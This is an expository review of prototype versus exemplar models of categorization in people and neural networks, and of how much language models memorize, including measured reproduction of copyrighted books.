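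A brain scan can separate the two models even when they predict the same answer. Both predict that people will call the prototype of the Febbles a Febble. In the prototype model, this animal matches the stored prototype perfectly, with a similarity of 1. The exemplar model instead compares it with the studied Febbles. It differs from each of them on two features, so its similarity to each is only 0.04 if every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. The researchers calculated each animal's total match under each model, then looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell with that total.

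Brain activity during learning showed both patterns. It followed the prototype model in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the lower front of the brain, and in the front part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. It followed the exemplar model in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex, two areas towards the side of the brain. These areas roughly matched those in the earlier conflicting studies, which suggests that both studies had detected something real.

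The evidence for separate areas is uneven. In the two exemplar areas, the exemplar signal was significantly stronger than the prototype signal. In the two prototype areas, the prototype signal was not significantly stronger during learning, so those areas may carry both signals. The exemplar signals were also no longer significant in the final test. Bowman and colleagues had not expected this and offer several explanations, including that memories of individual animals faded once the volunteers stopped studying them.

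The volunteers' answers changed in a similar way. During learning, they classified 83% of the studied animals correctly, against 77% of new animals at the same distance from the prototypes. In the final test, the difference was too small to be significant. Even during the second half of learning, the prototype model described most volunteers' answers better than the exemplar model did, although the scans also showed exemplar signals. A person may therefore store individual cases that have little visible effect on their answers.

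### What moves people from one strategy to the other

The size and coherence of the categories matter a great deal. Smith and Minda tested this in 1998 with nonsense words. In one version, each category had seven words, and the two prototypes were "gafuzi" and "wysero". The first category might include "gafuri", which shares five of its six letters with "gafuzi". Two different words from the same category shared 3.5 letters on average, while two from opposite categories shared 2.1. The gap between these averages is far smaller in the 5-4 structure.

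With larger, more distinct categories, the prototype model better described how people categorized items early in training, but the exemplar model gradually overtook it. With small, poorly separated categories, the exemplar model did better from the start. Smith and Minda suggest that when a few items are repeated often, people may simply learn a name for each one.

These experiments don't separate the effect of seeing more cases from the effect of seeing the same cases more often. The 32 students in the first nonsense-word experiment went through the same 14 words 28 times, for 392 answers each, so it's not surprising that they remembered individual words. Someone who sees a thousand different robins once each also gets practice at recognizing robins, but has little chance to memorize any one of them.

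More practice doesn't always move people from prototypes to exemplars. Vanpaemel and colleagues' best model for the early-learning results on the 5-4 cards was almost an exemplar model, with only two cards merged into an average. Bowman and colleagues found no switch in either direction during training, and prototype and exemplar signals both tended to grow stronger.

Bowman and colleagues also tried to encourage people to rely on exemplars by showing them labeled animals instead of having them guess and be corrected. In their earlier study, the prototype model described 73% of people reliably better than the exemplar model did. In the final test of the new study, it described 66% of people better. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the change in training may have had little effect. Keeping the animals close to their prototypes seems to have mattered more.

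### Using these methods on machines

Researchers can apply the same methods to neural networks, but each has a known way of misleading them:

| Method | With a neural network | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer items | Train on a few cases, then test new ones on which the exemplar and prototype models disagree | If even distant records count for a lot, an exemplar learner can answer like a prototype learner |
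| Dissociation | Damage the network and see whether one ability fails while another survives | One test may tolerate damage better, or may not require the training at all |
| Formal model comparison | Fit several models to the network's answers and see which has the smallest error | The winner is only the best of the models that someone tried |
| Internal measurement | Look for activity inside the network that follows one model's predictions | The activity may have no effect on the answer, and a signal that nobody detects may still exist |

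Because of Palmeri and Flanery's result, a researcher who damages a network and finds that it can still sort birds needs to give the same test to a network that never saw those birds. This comparison is easier to make with networks than with people, since a researcher can train a second network of the same design without the birds. Researchers can also freeze the weights during the test so that the test items don't change them. A language model may still pick up a category from several examples in the same prompt, so each test item should go in a separate prompt.

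Both models tend to fit good learners well, so a formal comparison depends on the difference between the two fits. Bowman and colleagues estimated how large a difference could arise by chance, and by that standard they couldn't tell which model fit better for 66% of their volunteers in the first half of learning. Averaging people's answers can also hide differences between them. Smith and Minda report that pooling volunteers' results had put the prototype model at a disadvantage, even though it described many of the individuals well. Networks trained from different random starting weights may also differ, so researchers should fit the models to each network separately before averaging anything.

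A brain scan can show that activity follows the similarity between a new Febble and the ones a volunteer studied, but not whether the volunteer would have answered differently without that activity. Researchers can test this in a neural network by changing the activity directly and running the same picture through again.

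## What happens when neural networks are given the psychologists' tests?

Neural networks behave like exemplar learners in some tests and like rule or prototype learners in others. The result depends on the task, the training data, and whether the network has to use its weights or its prompt, the text a user gives it. Psychologists began each of their models with a claim about memory. Lee points out in *What Neural Networks Put Second* that for neural networks, the question of memory comes second to making the network perform well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it stores. In most of their tests they measure only the network's answers, and a learner that stores every case can answer much like one that stores a summary.

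### Daxes and feps

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test that works on almost any network that sorts things into categories. In their illustration, a learner sees colored shapes with made-up labels. Green shapes are "daxes" and purple shapes are "feps", whatever their shape. The green circle never appears in training, and the learner has to label it at the end. Separate copies of the learner train on three different sets of pictures:

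- **Cue conflict:** green diamonds (dax) and purple circles (fep). Color and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner picks up more easily.
- **Zero-shot:** green diamonds (dax) and purple diamonds (fep). Only color separates the labels, and the learner has never seen a circle.
- **Partial exposure:** green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) and purple circles (fep). Color still gives the right label every time, but every circle so far has been a fep.

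Two subtractions then separate a preference for one feature from a preference for exemplars or rules:

feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A learner that has found the color rule ignores the purple circles, so its exemplar bias is zero. An exemplar learner does worse after seeing them, because the green circle now resembles some feps in shape. The formulas from the psychologists' models show by how much. The table gives the chance of calling the green circle a dax if every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, daxes and feps are equally common, and half the feps in partial exposure are circles:

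| Learner | Cue conflict | Zero-shot | Partial exposure | Exemplar bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 (may choose color or shape) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exemplar model | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.208 |
| Prototype model (averages) | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.691 | 0.142 |

The prototype model also shows an "exemplar bias", although it stores no individual examples, because Dasgupta and colleagues call a decision exemplar-based if it draws on many features and rule-based if it draws on as few as possible. A high exemplar bias is good evidence against a simple rule, but it doesn't show that the network stores examples.

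The researchers first checked the measure on points in a plane, using models they already understood. Linear logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, had no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process, which compares new points with the training points, had a lot. Neural networks fell in between, and wider networks had more exemplar bias than narrow ones.

They then trained a small network to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% in partial exposure. Much of that drop probably comes from feature bias, because it is easier to learn whether a review contains one particular word than whether the reviewer liked the movie. In cue conflict the network got only 19.7% right, whereas an exemplar learner that gave both features equal attention would get at least 50%.

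Photographs of celebrities give better evidence, because the researchers compared six pairs of features with different amounts of feature bias. The results implied some exemplar bias even for a pair with no feature bias. In one case, networks learned to tell men from women and then had to classify blond men, whom they had never seen. They got 75% right after training on no blond people, but only 60% when blond women were added to the training data. Other training mixtures with the same overall correlation between the two features did not lower accuracy, so a general sensitivity to correlations doesn't explain the drop.

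### Weights and prompts

Later the same year, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They gave the partial-exposure test to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer can use information stored in its weights during training, and it can also use examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

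Each item was 64 numbers, 32 for each feature. To test the weights, the researchers trained small transformers on partial-exposure items with fixed labels and put nothing useful in the prompt. To test the prompt, they first trained transformers on short lists whose labels changed at random from one list to the next, so the network had to look the labels up. Then they put partial-exposure items in the prompt.

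The transformers followed the rule completely when the information was in their weights. When it was in the prompt, they chose the label that fitted the first feature about as often as the one that fitted the second. If they had been guessing, they would also have picked a third label that was in the prompts.

The prompt result doesn't contradict the earlier work, which tested only weights. It also reveals little about storage, since the network can compare the examples in the prompt. The conflict is over the weights. Differences in scoring can't explain it, because a transformer that always follows the rule would also have no exemplar bias by the earlier formula. The remaining explanations are the task and the design of the network, both of which affected the scores in Dasgupta and colleagues' own results. Different kinds of model scored differently on the same points, and the same image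 networks scored differently on different pairs of features.

Part of the explanation may be that the transformers had two equally clear features to learn from, unlike a network that has to recognize sentiment. But the points in a plane also had two equally clear features, and ordinary networks still showed some exemplar bias on them. Neither paper tested transformers on the photographs or image networks on the lists of numbers, so the results can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the network type.

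Chan and colleagues also put the test into the prompts of ordinary language models, using color words, shape words and nonsense labels. A model with 1 billion weights answered like an exemplar learner. A model with 7 billion followed the rule more often, and one with 70 billion more often still, though not always. The researchers suspect that language teaches models this habit because so much of it follows rules. In support, they showed that a small transformer learns to follow rules from its prompt if its training requires it. Making the small transformers larger without changing their training did not teach them to do this.

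### Newer tests on language models

Recent studies go further than the 2022 tests by looking inside the models or controlling what they read. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model identifies what the words in a list have in common. The study used five small open models from the Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 families and about 100 familiar concepts, such as birds and sports.

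Researchers gave a model four words from one concept, such as four sports, and recorded its internal activity at the last word. They then gave it the last word alone and subtracted that recording from the first. The difference shows what the other three words contributed. To predict this difference, they averaged the four words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words before the model takes context into account) and multiplied the average by a fixed table of numbers that gives some features more weight. One of these features roughly separated foods from tools.

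Across most layers, this reweighted average reached more than 80% of the best score possible for any method that ignores word order. It also worked for concepts that the researchers had left out when fitting the table. An average without the reweighting did much worse, and a more flexible method did no better than the reweighted average. To test whether the activity affects the model's answers, the researchers added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal state. Other words from that concept became more likely and unrelated words less likely, while patterns from a different concept had little effect.

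That is strong evidence for something like a prototype, with attention weights that the model learned beforehand, but it doesn't rule out exemplars. Apart from scaling, the score that Lepori and colleagues give a candidate word is the average of its scores against each of the four listed words, so a learner that kept the four words separate could produce the same score. The generalized context model would make different predictions, because it favors close matches, but they did not include it in their comparison. And the reweighting improved predictions of the models' actual answers for only three of the five.

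*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares the two classic models more directly. The researchers took representations of objects from language models and used them to sort the objects into categories. Sorting by similarity to each category's average was 90.9% correct, and sorting by similarity to individual members was 87.5% correct. Because the researchers did the sorting themselves, the results show that the representations suit both methods, but not which one a language model uses.

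In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested the category knowledge in models' weights. They took 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast", and measured how strongly a model expected the feature after different sentence openings. A model with a flexible idea of airplanes should expect "fast" about as strongly after "Red airplanes are" as after "Airplanes are". It should expect "fast" more strongly for airplanes with strong engines, less for airplanes with broken engines, and least after "Slow airplanes are".

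Ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion weights) and two OLMo 3 models (7 billion and 32 billion) mostly failed to adjust in this way. The smallest Pythia model predicted the feature more strongly in strengthening contexts for 81.9% of the pairs. The larger OLMo 3 model did so for 49.7%, about chance. No model ranked the weakening context above the contradictory one for more than about a quarter of the pairs.

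One measure did improve with size. It counted how often a model predicted the feature at least about as strongly after a plain opening like "Airplanes are" as after one with an irrelevant detail, like "Red airplanes are". The smallest model did so for 71.4% of pairs, and two of the larger Pythia models did so for 95.5%. But a model that had memorized the sentence "Airplanes are fast" and learned nothing else about airplanes would also pass this check. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize such statements more strongly.

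To test the effect of the training data, they trained a network with 68 million weights on simple stories, with added sentences about two invented categories. One of these was "pezzdens", which are fast. The results depended on what the sentences were like:

| Added sentences | Plain opening at least as strong as irrelevant context | Strengthening context raises expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the bare fact | 90% | 3% |
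| Tie the feature to circumstances | 35% | 62% |

A mixture of all the sentence types did best overall, passing 51% of all checks, compared with about 47% for repetition. The experiment used only two invented categories and one small network, so its evidence is limited. In the existing models, the links between training data and performance were weak and mostly not significant. Still, the experiment shows that the same network design can learn something close to a memorized sentence or a more flexible concept, depending on its training text.

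Whether a model relies on rules or examples also seems to depend on the subject matter. In the number game, people see numbers from a hidden set and judge which others belong. After seeing 16, someone might accept 32 because it is also a power of two, or 17 because it is close. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that people move easily between rules and similarity, while language models rely more on mathematical rules and need more examples. With words, language models may rely less on rules. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model turned made-up adjectives such as "friquish" into nouns, apparently by analogy with words it knew rather than by a grammatical rule. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people also depart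 from rules in many cases, so this need not be a failing.

### What networks learn first

When Smith and Minda's volunteers learned large, distinct categories, they moved from prototypes towards exemplars with practice. Baetu and Shultz (2010), in *Development of Prototype Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization*, looked for the same shift in 600 cascade-correlation networks, which start with only inputs and outputs and add units as they learn. The networks learned to reproduce 60 patterns from four categories, and different networks went through the patterns between 5 and 700 times. The researchers measured two differences in error:

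prototype effect = error on patterns far from the prototype − error on patterns close to it

exemplar effect = error on new patterns − error on trained patterns

The exemplar effect grew throughout training. With distinct categories, the prototype effect on trained patterns was larger early in training and then shrank, much as it does in people. With overlapping categories, the exemplar effect was larger and the prototype effect reversed.

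The shrinking prototype effect is weak evidence about what the networks stored. Error on the trained patterns was close to zero by the end of training, so the difference between patterns far from the prototype and patterns close to it had to shrink in any case. On new patterns the prototype effect grew with training, especially when the categories were distinct, so the networks probably kept improving their summaries of the categories while they memorized the training patterns. The exemplar effect shows that the networks memorized patterns, but it doesn't show how they judged new ones.

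A 2026 study by Jian and Manning found a similar order in GPT-2, an early language model. The model began to treat verbs like "give" and "sell" differently from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it distinguished "give" from "sell". A simple word-counting program showed the reverse order, so Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstractions first.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulated learners that only memorize. These learners keep a separate record of the words that follow each verb and share nothing between verbs. One of them started with no information and moved smoothly toward each verb's true pattern, yet it still seemed to learn the classes first in 85% of 5,400 runs. This is largely because the test for classes detects any consistent difference, however small, while the test for individual verbs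 requires a difference of a fixed size.

Another of their learners counts words but adds a constant k to every count, which makes it more cautious. Suppose there are 1,000 possible next words and the learner has seen "give" only once. It estimates the probability of the word that followed as (1 + k) ÷ (1 + 1,000k), which is 9% if k is 0.01 but only 0.11% if k is 10. With a small k, chance events make individual verbs look different almost at once, and the learner seems to learn items first, whereas with a large k it seems to learn classes first. The order of learning therefore can't show whether a network has formed an abstraction.

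### Is every trained network an exemplar model?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, tries to answer the question mathematically. Gradient descent is the usual way of training neural networks, in small steps that lower the loss. A kernel machine stores its training examples and computes its output for a new case by adding up that case's similarities to them, much as an exemplar model does.

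The argument follows the effect of a single training step. Each example pushes the weights that affect the network's output for that example, and it pushes harder when the error is larger. Those pushes change the output for a new case only if the same weights affect the new case too. The change is therefore a sum over the training examples, in which each one counts according to its error and its overlap with the new case. Adding up all the steps gives

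output for x = starting output for x + Σ aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training example, and K(x, xᵢ), the path kernel, is its overlap with x summed over training. The number aᵢ is the strength and direction of the example's pull. Domingos concludes that the weights are in effect a superposition of the training examples.

A tiny network shows why this doesn't settle what is stored. Give it two weights, one for "flies" and one for "has feathers", and let its output be the sum of the weights for the features an animal has. Start both weights at zero and train on a robin, which has both features and should get 1 for "bird", and a bat, which only flies and should get 0. The weights settle at 0 for flying and 1 for feathers, which is exactly the rule "it has feathers". For every possible animal, the output also equals

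(features shared with the robin) − (features shared with the bat)

A penguin shares feathers with the robin and nothing with the bat, so it gets a score of 1. The network follows a pure rule, and its output is also purely a sum of similarities.

If the same network trains only on a penguin, its weights again settle at 0 and 1. The two finished networks are identical, but one network's sum has terms for a robin and a bat, and the other's has a term for a penguin. The sum describes how a network reached its weights, and it may be impossible to tell from the weights alone which examples were involved. Deleting an example's term from the sum also differs from never training on that example. Without the bat's term, the robin would get 2, but a network trained only on the robin would give it 1.

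Other objections concern the mathematics. In most networks the numbers aᵢ change with the new case, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they stay fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence difficult to interpret, although they found that the kernel helps explain predictions in simple cases. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, show that steps of realistic size cause significant errors, and they derive an exact version for networks that sort things into classes. But even the exact formula can't be used to distinguish a network that keeps records from one that follows a rule, because it fits both.

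Domingos also takes the result to cast doubt on the idea that networks discover new ways of representing their data. That doesn't follow, because K depends on the weights at every stage of training, so what the network has learned can shape what counts as similar. An experiment in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) shows how much this matters. Small transformers learned to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray removed all direct feedback on one of them.

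Predicting from similarity to the other patterns gives the wrong answer here. If the hidden pattern is 111, the correct next value is 1, but the three patterns that differ from it in a single cell all lead to 0. If each mismatched cell multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model has only a 16% chance of getting it right. Gray proves that a range of similarity-based methods fail in the same way.

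The transformers still had indirect evidence about the missing answer, because they predicted several steps in a row and a wrong guess about the hidden pattern spoiled later predictions. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing answer. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns where runs had failed at first. Gray examined two of the successful networks and found that their calculations matched the odd-number rule. The proof covers only similarity between the patterns themselves, so Domingos's formula could still describe these networks, but only if its measure of similarity already reflects the rule.

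## How much do large models memorize?

Gray's transformers found a rule that fitted their data, but networks can also learn data that follow no rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on a standard set of small photographs with random labels, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". Nothing in the pictures predicts such labels, so a network can get them right only by learning each one individually.

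One image network learned all the random labels but scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing among ten categories would give. When the same network trained on the true labels, it again got every training picture right and scored 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, another network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. It still learned about 90% when the researchers used standard techniques for preventing overfitting.

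If a network's design and training allow perfect memorization, it can't generalize solely because they prevent memorization and force it to find patterns. Researchers had often given that explanation, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats generalization in such networks as a puzzle. But a network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, so the experiment doesn't show how much networks memorize when there are patterns to find.

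### Why rare cases might need memorizing

The memorization score measures this by comparing networks trained with and without a given example. The example is new to networks trained without it, so the average score should match the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. For the network above, that average is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. The network memorized in both cases, but far more with random labels because they had no pattern to learn.

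Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some of this memorization is necessary for the best accuracy. Suppose a collection of bird photographs contains hundreds of robins and many kinds of picture that appear only once, including a penguin and a heron reflected in a car window. Penguins make up about one in a thousand of all bird photographs, but nothing like the heron picture will ever turn up again. The learner can't tell which of its one-off pictures are of kinds it will see again. It does best to memorize both, because memorizing the penguin will help with future penguins and memorizing the heron does almost no harm.

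The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels, because a wrong label on an unusual picture looks just like a right one. A mislabeled picture of a robin is different, since the mistake is detectable by comparison with hundreds of other robin pictures.

How much memorization matters depends on how many cases are rare. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds of picture and 50,000 training examples. The kinds follow a long-tailed distribution in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate on new pictures. With ten categories, a learner that merely guesses on these examples gets nine in ten of them wrong. This raises its error rate by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or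 7 percentage points, when the best possible error rate is about 15%.

The argument assumes that what the network learns about one penguin carries over to other penguins. This clearly holds for methods that compare new cases with stored ones, and Feldman thinks it is likely to hold for deep networks too. Under the theory, then, networks should behave somewhat like exemplar learners on rare cases.

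Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real pictures. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures in ImageNet, because leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. Each picture was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, and they scored it by comparing the two groups. They trained another 4,000 networks on each of two smaller collections.

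About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Pictures with scores near zero tended to be typical of their category, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Models memorized far less when trained on handwritten digits, which vary much less. Removing the memorized 32% of ImageNet from the training data lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the memorized pictures contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabeled.

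Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of pictures in which memorizing the training picture had helped the network classify the new one. They found about a thousand such pairs in CIFAR-100, one of the smaller collections. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and nearly all of the loss was on the new pictures in the pairs. This is what the theory predicts, although the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare cases also help when familiar features appear in new combinations.

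### Measuring memorization in text

Language models predict many words per passage rather than one label per picture, and researchers measure their memorization in several ways. Verbatim recall is the share of training passages that a model reproduces word for word. Counterfactual memorization, which applies Feldman's score to text, is how much better models predict a passage if they trained on it than if they didn't. Capacity is the most information, in bits, that a model can hold about its training data.

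These measures can give different results for the same passage. A model may recite the opening of a famous speech perfectly, but the opening's counterfactual score is close to zero if thousands of other web pages quote the speech. An odd table that appears on only one page may have a high counterfactual score even if the model never reproduces it in full.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the counterfactual measure to filter out common knowledge. According to a survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the experiments compared 400 models trained on different subsets of the data. The most strongly memorized texts were generally unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual pages. But the models were far smaller than GPT-3, and training hundreds of large models to repeat the test would be very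 expensive.

Most studies measure verbatim recall. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, and attribute much of the uncertainty to imprecise tools.

### How many bits fit in a model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures capacity by treating a model as a compression program. The better the model predicts a passage, the fewer bits it takes to store the passage with the model's help. If the model gives the passage a probability p, the passage takes −log₂ p bits, so a passage with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

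They first trained small GPT-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits and a string takes 704. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. If a string takes only 4 bits to encode using the trained model, the model has memorized the other 700.

As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can hold about 5,100 of the strings. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits did not store anything.

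Real text does have patterns, so Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model that had trained on much more text:

memorized bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts the passage better

Suppose a news story takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under study. The 50-bit difference counts as memorization, and the rest of what the model can predict counts as generalization. If the model under study needed 220 bits instead, the score would be zero. A sum that any competent model can work out also scores about zero, because the reference model predicts the answer too. One weakness is that the reference model was also trained on the story, so the method counts any part that model memorized as generalization.

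On real text, the models memorized until they were roughly full. After that, they memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that models generalize because, without room for every passage, they have to share information between passages. But lack of room can't be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues' network generalized when the labels were true even though it had room to memorize every label. It had 1.6 million weights, and 50,000 labels from ten categories contain only about 166,000 bits.

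Other capacity estimates differ. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), an earlier study of made-up facts found that models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to another family of transformers and got about 0.78 bits per weight. These figures measure how much the models stored under particular training conditions, so a model with a different design or longer training might store more.

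Even by the highest estimate, a large model can't memorize all its training data. A model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits at 3.6 bits each, if the figure applies at that size. Morris and colleagues mention one such model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token, or about a tenth of a bit for a 50-token passage. This is only an average, like the one or two bytes per picture in Stable Diffusion, so the model could still memorize some texts in full. If a book has 100,000 tokens and takes 3 bits per token to memorize, the model has room for 96,000 books, provided it stores nothing else.

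### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

Measurements on individual books confirm that memorization is uneven. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covered 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. It counted a 50-token passage as recalled if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing with exactly those tokens. This test is demanding because a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance produces all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

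Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, recalled about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that supplied the books. It recalled less than 2% of the text for most of the 200 books. But it recalled 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and in a separate test it generated nearly the entire book in order. No model in the comparison recalled more than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

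As a check, the researchers ran the same measurement on books published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion, so chance can't explain the high figures.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too, even though their developers try to prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between tests, so the figures don't rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights contain. Most tests on other books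 produced 10% or less.

A fixed threshold misses text that a model has memorized too weakly to reproduce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set the threshold by comparison instead. They paired each of four books with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. After removing quotations from older works, they took the highest probability of any 50-token passage in the newer book as the most that predictability could explain. That probability was never higher than about 1 in 10²¹. Any passage above it in the older book counted as memorized:

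| Book | Share memorized by Llama 3.1 70B | Share at a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no memorization. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, so the model had memorized far more of it than a user would see. Some passages may have scored just above the threshold without being memorized, because years of reviews and plot summaries could make the older books' names and events easier to predict, even for a model not trained on the books themselves. The shares at the higher threshold are therefore more reliable evidence of memorization.

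### What makes a model memorize more

Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of memorization. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that verbatim recall rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. They found the same relationship for model size and for the length of the preceding text the model receives. Removing duplicates can cut memorization by up to a factor of ten, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier work.

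It is less clear how far repetition keeps adding to memorization. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that copies beyond the fifth made little difference once the analysis accounted for other features of the text. The size of the training set also matters. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted test passages. The same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger training set, an effect the researchers call dilution.

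Counts of exact copies also miss passages that differ by a few words. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) searched for such near-duplicates in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Of the sequences that appeared exactly 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 near-duplicates. Near-duplicates add to memorization, so a developer who removes only exact copies may leave much of the repetition in place. Near-duplicates also make studies of repetition harder to interpret, because a passage with 32 exact copies may in effect have 64.

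Larger models generally memorize more, but training also makes a big difference at any size. Llama 3.1 70B recalled 49.1% of the novel *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers recalled 3.9% and 5.8%. Newer Llama models also tended to recall more than older ones of the same size. *Position* (2026) cites recent studies in which models were more likely to memorize text that came later in training, so the timing of a passage may matter too.

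Developers can also reduce verbatim recall deliberately. The open language model *Apertus* (2025) was trained with a loss that leaves out selected tokens, so it never practiced predicting a whole passage without gaps. Its developers inserted passages from old books into the training data at different rates, and recall stayed at the baseline however often a passage appeared. Repetition therefore need not lead to word-for-word recall, but the model could still have memorized much of what the passages said.

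### Reproducing text without storing it

A model can also produce a passage correctly without having memorized it. Anyone who knows how to count can continue "1, 2, 3", and a model that has read many software licenses can complete a new one that follows the usual template. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* calls this "reconstruction", and uses "recitation" for text with many copies in the training data and "recollection" for rare text.

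Models did better on recitation and recollection when the opening words were unusual, probably because an odd phrase leads to only one continuation. This didn't hold for reconstruction, where an ordinary opening may be the start of a familiar template.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how often a model reproduces text only because the text is predictable. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later entries it had not seen. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent recall could therefore come from prediction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are much better evidence of memorization.

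Some researchers doubt that recall is evidence of memorization. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large datasets without duplicates, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) makes a related case. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that supposedly unseen text often has near-duplicates in the training data, and that a negative result with one method doesn't invalidate positive results with another. The findings are compatible because Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, whereas a famous novel may appear in the training data many times, in whole or in quotations.

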